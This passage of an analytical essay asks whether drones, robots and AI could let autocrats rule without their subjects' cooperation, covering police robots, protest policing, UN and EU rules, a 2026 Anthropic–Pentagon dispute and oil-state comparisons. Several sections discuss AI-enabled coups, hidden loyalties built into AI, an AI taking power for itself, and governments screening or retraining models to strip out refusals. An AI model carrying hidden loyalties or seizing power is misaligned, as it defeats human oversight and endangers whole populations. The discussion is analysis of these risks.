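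American police have also killed with a robot. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot dead five officers and then held out in a building. Police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. In November 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots this way in extreme cases. They reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry, a way of stopping such a policy that people living under an autocrat do not have.

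Several governments have used remote-controlled machines against crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. In 2022, they installed turrets in the occupied West Bank that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target, but a soldier decides when to fire. Police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers in February 2024. Some farmers flew kites to try to bring them down.

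Other governments have used drones to kill. In September 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death, Iran attacked the bases of exiled Kurdish opposition groups in Iraq with missiles and explosive drones. In March 2025, a task force of Haiti's unelected government began using small explosive drones against gangs in the capital. The drones have killed hundreds of people, including children, in districts that the police could barely enter. Haiti is the closest case to what Smith and Roff described, because the government uses drones to make up for a weak police force. But the targets are mostly heavily armed gangs rather than protesters, and foreign contractors have helped run the operation.

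All these machines had human operators, and there is no well-documented case of a government using weapons that choose their own targets against protesters. China's army displayed robot dogs carrying rifles during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, but no government appears to have used such robots on a crowd. Iran's rulers relied on thousands of armed men when they faced a nationwide uprising in January 2026.

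However, human operators may not restrain a ruler much. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, even though the pilots could see their victims on video. But those victims were foreigners in wartime, and pilots might be less willing to kill people from their own city.

### Rules on autonomous force

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The rules will probably not cover policing. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2001, its members extended it from wars between states to civil wars, but expressly left out "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The new rules could therefore restrict a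 government's use of autonomous drones against rebels in a civil war but not against a crowd of protesters. Members could still include policing, because the convention lets them choose a different scope for a new agreement.

Human rights law already applies to policing. Under UN principles from 1990, officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Governments have the same duty when they use machines. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that autonomous weapons could not judge when killing is unavoidable, and it wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war. But the 1990 principles are not legally binding, and a ruler willing to have soldiers shoot protesters is unlikely to start obeying them when he switches to drones.

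### Rules on live facial recognition

The European Union has stricter rules on identifying people than any international agreement has on automated force. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious and imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act also forbids any decision that harms a person legally based only on the software's output, so a human has to agree before an arrest.

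Attending a banned march is not one of the listed crimes, so the Act would not let Hungarian police scan a Pride march live to fine the people in it. Police face looser conditions when they compare photographs with a database days later, and the prospect of a later fine may deter people from attending as much as an immediate one.

The Act does not apply to systems that a government uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. Rulers who face mass protests often describe them as a threat to national security. A European government that made this claim could try to use the exemption to scan the crowd, and judges would have to decide whether the claim was true.

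## Whose cooperation a ruler with automated forces would still need

A ruler who replaced his riot police with machines would need fewer people to obey him during a protest. He would still need people to maintain and command the machines, and to run the economy that pays for them. Any of these people could refuse, as soldiers have, but their refusal would restrain him only if he could not quickly replace them or manage without them.

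### Crews and engineers

Unmanned aircraft can need a lot of people. The US Air Force has estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours takes about 168 people, while a single F-16 fighter mission takes fewer than 100. An F-16 mission usually lasts only a few hours, though, so the Predator still needs fewer people per hour of flight. In the earlier example of 500 drones over a capital, automation cut the number of controllers from 1,500 to 75. If the drones were Predators, the ruler would need about 84,000 people in all, so saving 1,425 controllers would make little difference.

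Small drones need far fewer people than Predators do. Many of the people behind a Predator study its video, a job that software can increasingly do. Some police drones already return to a dock and recharge themselves. Suppose it takes 2,000 small drones to keep 500 in the air, and one technician can look after 40. Three shifts would then need 150 technicians. The ruler would depend on 225 people, including the 75 controllers.

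Technicians have helped bring down a ruler before. The Shah of Iran relied on air force technicians called *homafars* to maintain his advanced aircraft, and many of them sided with Khomeini. On the night of 9 February 1979, the Imperial Guard attacked rebellious technicians at an air base in Tehran. Civilians came to help the technicians and took weapons from the base, and two days later the army declared itself neutral.

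But the *homafars* did more than stop work. A strike by technicians takes effect much more slowly than a soldier's refusal to fire. If 2 per cent of the working machines in an unserviced fleet broke down each day, about 82 per cent of the fleet would still be working after ten days, by which time many revolts are over. Programmers could act faster, because one who can send an update to every drone might ground them all, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire takes only one rifle out of action. Automation therefore reduces the number of people a ruler needs but gives some of them far more power over him.

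The ruler could try to use the machines to force their crews to work. Threatening a crew with the drones it services would be pointless if it could refuse to prepare them. He could threaten the crew with drones from another base, but only while the crew there obeyed. Like Mobutu, he would be relying on his opponents not to act together.

### Officers and insiders

Whoever controls the software could also turn the machines on the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without the cooperation of many others. They think the danger is greatest where AI systems are loyal to one leader, where someone has built in a loyalty that others cannot detect, or where very few people can use the most capable systems. They are mainly concerned that officials or company heads could take over a country, including a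 democracy, but an autocrat has the same reason to worry about his own officials.

A plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. If each plotter has a 5 per cent chance of informing the ruler, a plot of 20 officers has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot of three has an 86 per cent chance. The ruler may therefore face less risk of a popular revolt but more risk of a coup by insiders.

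He could guard against this by dividing control, which changes the guardianship dilemma but doesn't remove it. Suppose that five commanders are each 95 per cent likely to be loyal. If any one of them can use the fleet alone, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is disloyal and able to betray him. If all five must agree, there is also a 23 per cent chance that at least one will block an order to put down a revolt. If the agreement of any three is enough, both risks fall to about 0.1 per cent.

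Software can enforce such a rule more strictly than an army can, so automation might make a ruler safer from coups as well as revolts. But the calculation holds only if the commanders decide independently. In a crisis, each would wonder whether the others still expected the ruler to survive, and three might change their minds together. The ruler would also have to trust the people who wrote and installed the software.

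The machines might also be unreliable. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, with few people left to keep it in check. If its goals differed from his, it could take power for itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because outsiders can hack it, it has no sense of loyalty or sacrifice, and it will leave many citizens unemployed and discontented.

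Hacking is the most serious of these problems for the ruler, because a foreign government could do it without persuading any of his officers. Unemployed citizens threaten him only if they can still revolt, and whether they can is in dispute. Automated forces' lack of loyalty matters less than it seems, because a ruler who buys soldiers' obedience doesn't have their loyalty either.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

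Most rulers would have to get their software from a company, and a 2026 dispute in the United States tested what happens when a company sets limits. That February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide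 Claude without the restrictions. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon had no interest in either of the things Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about whether a supplier may set limits beyond those in the law.

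Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that its label under one procurement law was invalid. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a label under another law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorised national security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

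The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

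### How much a supplier's refusal can do

The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Trump's order, and by May eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the terms, because OpenAI's agreement includes similar limits (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

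A supplier also has little control after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions for military users existed only in a contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down the model once the Pentagon had it.

Earlier cases also suggest that one company's refusal achieves little by itself. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. In 2018, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video lapse after thousands of its employees protested, but it was one of the eight companies that signed in 2026.

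An autocrat can put more pressure on domestic companies, which have little chance of winning in court. A 2017 Chinese law, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Foreign suppliers are harder to coerce. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for the F-14 fighters it had sold to the Shah, but Iran kept some flying for decades by stripping others for parts and smuggling in more. Some newer machines can be disabled immediately from a distance. In 2022, Russian troops stole tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and found that someone had locked them remotely.

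A ruler who buys drones abroad might need a foreign government's consent as much as his own soldiers'. Needing this consent would protect his population only if the foreign government cared how he treated them, and he could buy from a country whose government did not.

### Machines that refuse orders

The software itself might refuse orders even if its supplier could not intervene. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break important laws even on their user's orders. Such a rule would be most useful in a country where the law already restrains the government. In Russia, where joining an unauthorised march is illegal, a law-abiding machine could help to arrest the marchers.

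A standard based on legitimacy, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem, but it requires someone other than the government to decide what is legitimate. Elected governments have reason to object to that. Thayer (2026) argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The argument appeared in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue with a company over individual uses.

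A model could also mistake a lawful operation against armed insurgents for an attack on protesters and refuse to help, and soldiers who relied on it might die. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

A narrow rule would interfere less with lawful government. Soldiers in many democracies must already refuse orders that are obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and their governments can still fight wars. A model could follow the same rule and leave doubtful cases to people and courts.

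But a ruler can find out in advance whether software will obey. In Leipzig, Hackenberg could not be sure his men would shoot unless he ordered them to. A government can give a model thousands of imaginary orders and reject it if it refuses too many. (The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before using it, though not for this purpose.) The ruler could also retrain a model whose weights the developer has published. Refusal by AI could therefore restrain a government that wants a particular company's model and will accept its limits, but it would do much less to restrain a government that can build its own model or modify an existing one.

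### Workers and taxpayers

Workers who have nothing to do with a ruler's automated forces can still strike. The Shah's government in Iran relied largely on oil revenue, and it needed tens of thousands of people to produce the oil. Oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and by January output had fallen by 4.8 million barrels a day.

Strikes lose their force if machines take over the work. In the earlier example, the ruler collected 25 from his subjects and machines produced another 200 for him. A general strike would cost him all his revenue without the machines but only a ninth of it with them. The exception is workers who are still needed to keep the machines running. If a thousand electricians ran the power stations, their strike could cost him the 200. He would have good reason to pay them generously, but no more reason than before to fund clinics for anyone else.

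Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can affect who stays in power through votes or a credible threat of revolt. If AI did the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would gain little by educating people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare this to oil states, some of which neglect their populations (the "resource curse"). They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

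Some of the examples in *The Intelligence Curse* are weak. It contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways. Much of the Congo's mineral wealth is also still in the ground, where it brings the government no revenue.

### What oil states do with the money

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources. Each was ruled throughout that period by an autocrat who had come to power in the 1970s, when the country was very poor. Under Sultan Qaboos, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept most of the money,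 they fell only from 263 to 109.

Oil money therefore does not always lead to neglect. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, states that most people in Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but this claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. The paper calls on governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to serve citizens. But a later government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and stop spending the proceeds on them, much as Richard II broke his promises to the peasants once they had gone home.

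Eibl and Hertog argue that oil states differ because their rulers face different kinds of threat. When Qaboos took power in 1970, Marxist rebels were fighting in the southern province of Dhofar with help from neighbouring South Yemen. He fought them, but he also needed to win over the people who might support them, so he offered amnesties and built schools, wells and roads. The best-known threat to Obiang was a plot by foreign mercenaries in 2004. Public services do little to stop mercenaries, so a ruler facing that kind of threat gains more from paying for guards.

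This comparison of two countries is some of the clearest support for the idea that fear of revolt, apart from the need for taxes, makes autocrats spend on the population, but it cannot prove it. Oil money reached Oman decades earlier, and Qaboos may have wanted to develop his country anyway. He also kept spending long after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s, though South Yemen survived until 1990. When Omanis protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 jobs.

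Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt led Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, but they argue that a ruler could always return to repression. AI, they say, would let him detect nearly every threat, and drones would defeat any uprising. For autocracies, the intelligence curse therefore depends on whether machines can both do people's work and prevent revolt.

AI wealth might even increase social spending if revolt remained possible. A ruler who spends on his subjects to reduce the risk of revolt has reason to spend more when office is worth more to him. If AI made office ten times as valuable, he would have reason to provide the same benefit even if it reduced his risk of overthrow by only a tenth as much. He would stop if machines made revolt so unlikely to succeed that the benefit reduced his risk by less than that.

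### Rebels with drones

Rebels can buy drones too. In October 2023, three ethnic armies in Myanmar attacked the military government's positions in northern Shan State, using commercial drones to drop explosives on outposts. They captured more than a hundred bases and outposts, and in August 2024 they took a regional army headquarters at Lashio.

The army then bought large numbers of drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China. In 2025 it recaptured several towns in the area. China, which wanted trade across the border to resume, pressured the rebels and arranged the return of Lashio. The rebels' early advantage seems to have come partly from adopting drones first, and a government with an air force and a powerful supplier could catch up within about two years. But the army still needed people even with drones, and it was so short of soldiers that it began conscripting civilians in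 2024.

Rebels in Syria also used explosive drones in the offensive that overthrew Assad in late 2024, but they faced soldiers who were already abandoning their posts. Neither case shows how rebels would fare against a government that relied on machines instead of soldiers who could desert. Rebels might then need drones just to hold their ground, and they would be competing with state factories.

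Drones are even less useful to unarmed protesters. Cheap drones make it harder for a ruler to control remote mountains, but they do little to protect people in a city square. A crowd that used them to drop explosives on the police would also lose the sympathy that has led soldiers to change sides.

### Can machines hold a country?

A common objection is that robots might win battles but could not run an occupation, because a hostile population can hide rebels and sabotage whatever the ruler wants to use. The United States had armed drones and almost complete control of the air in Afghanistan for two decades, and the Taliban still returned to power in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because an autocrat fighting for his life cannot withdraw as American troops did.

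Controlling a hostile population has usually taken many people. James Quinlivan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 1995 that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that rate, controlling a country of 30 million would take 600,000. Much of the British forces' work was searching houses, staffing checkpoints and finding out who supported the rebels. Cameras and software could do some of this, so the old ratio may overstate how many people a ruler would need in future.

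Xinjiang's experience suggests that a ruler with automated forces would still need a lot of people. While the authorities there were building one of the most intensive surveillance systems in the world, they advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year, according to researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. By contrast, evidence from elsewhere in China suggests that police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. Software may reduce the labour needed to watch a mostly quiet population but increase it where the state wants to search, detain and re-educate people on a large scale.

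A ruler who did not need his subjects' work might not try to govern them. He could expel or kill people who resisted, which would cost him little revenue if machines produced most of it. Or he could hold only the capital, the mines and the power stations, and leave everyone else alone. Equatorial Guinea's oil, for example, lies offshore, where villagers cannot easily interfere with it.

Pipelines and power lines on land are harder to guard. From 2006, militants in Nigeria's Niger Delta blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, at times cutting the country's oil output by a quarter or more. Nigeria held elections, but its government, like many autocracies, depended heavily on oil. In 2009 it offered the militants an amnesty and monthly payments, which eventually went to about 30,000 people. Most of the delta's millions of residents received nothing from the scheme.
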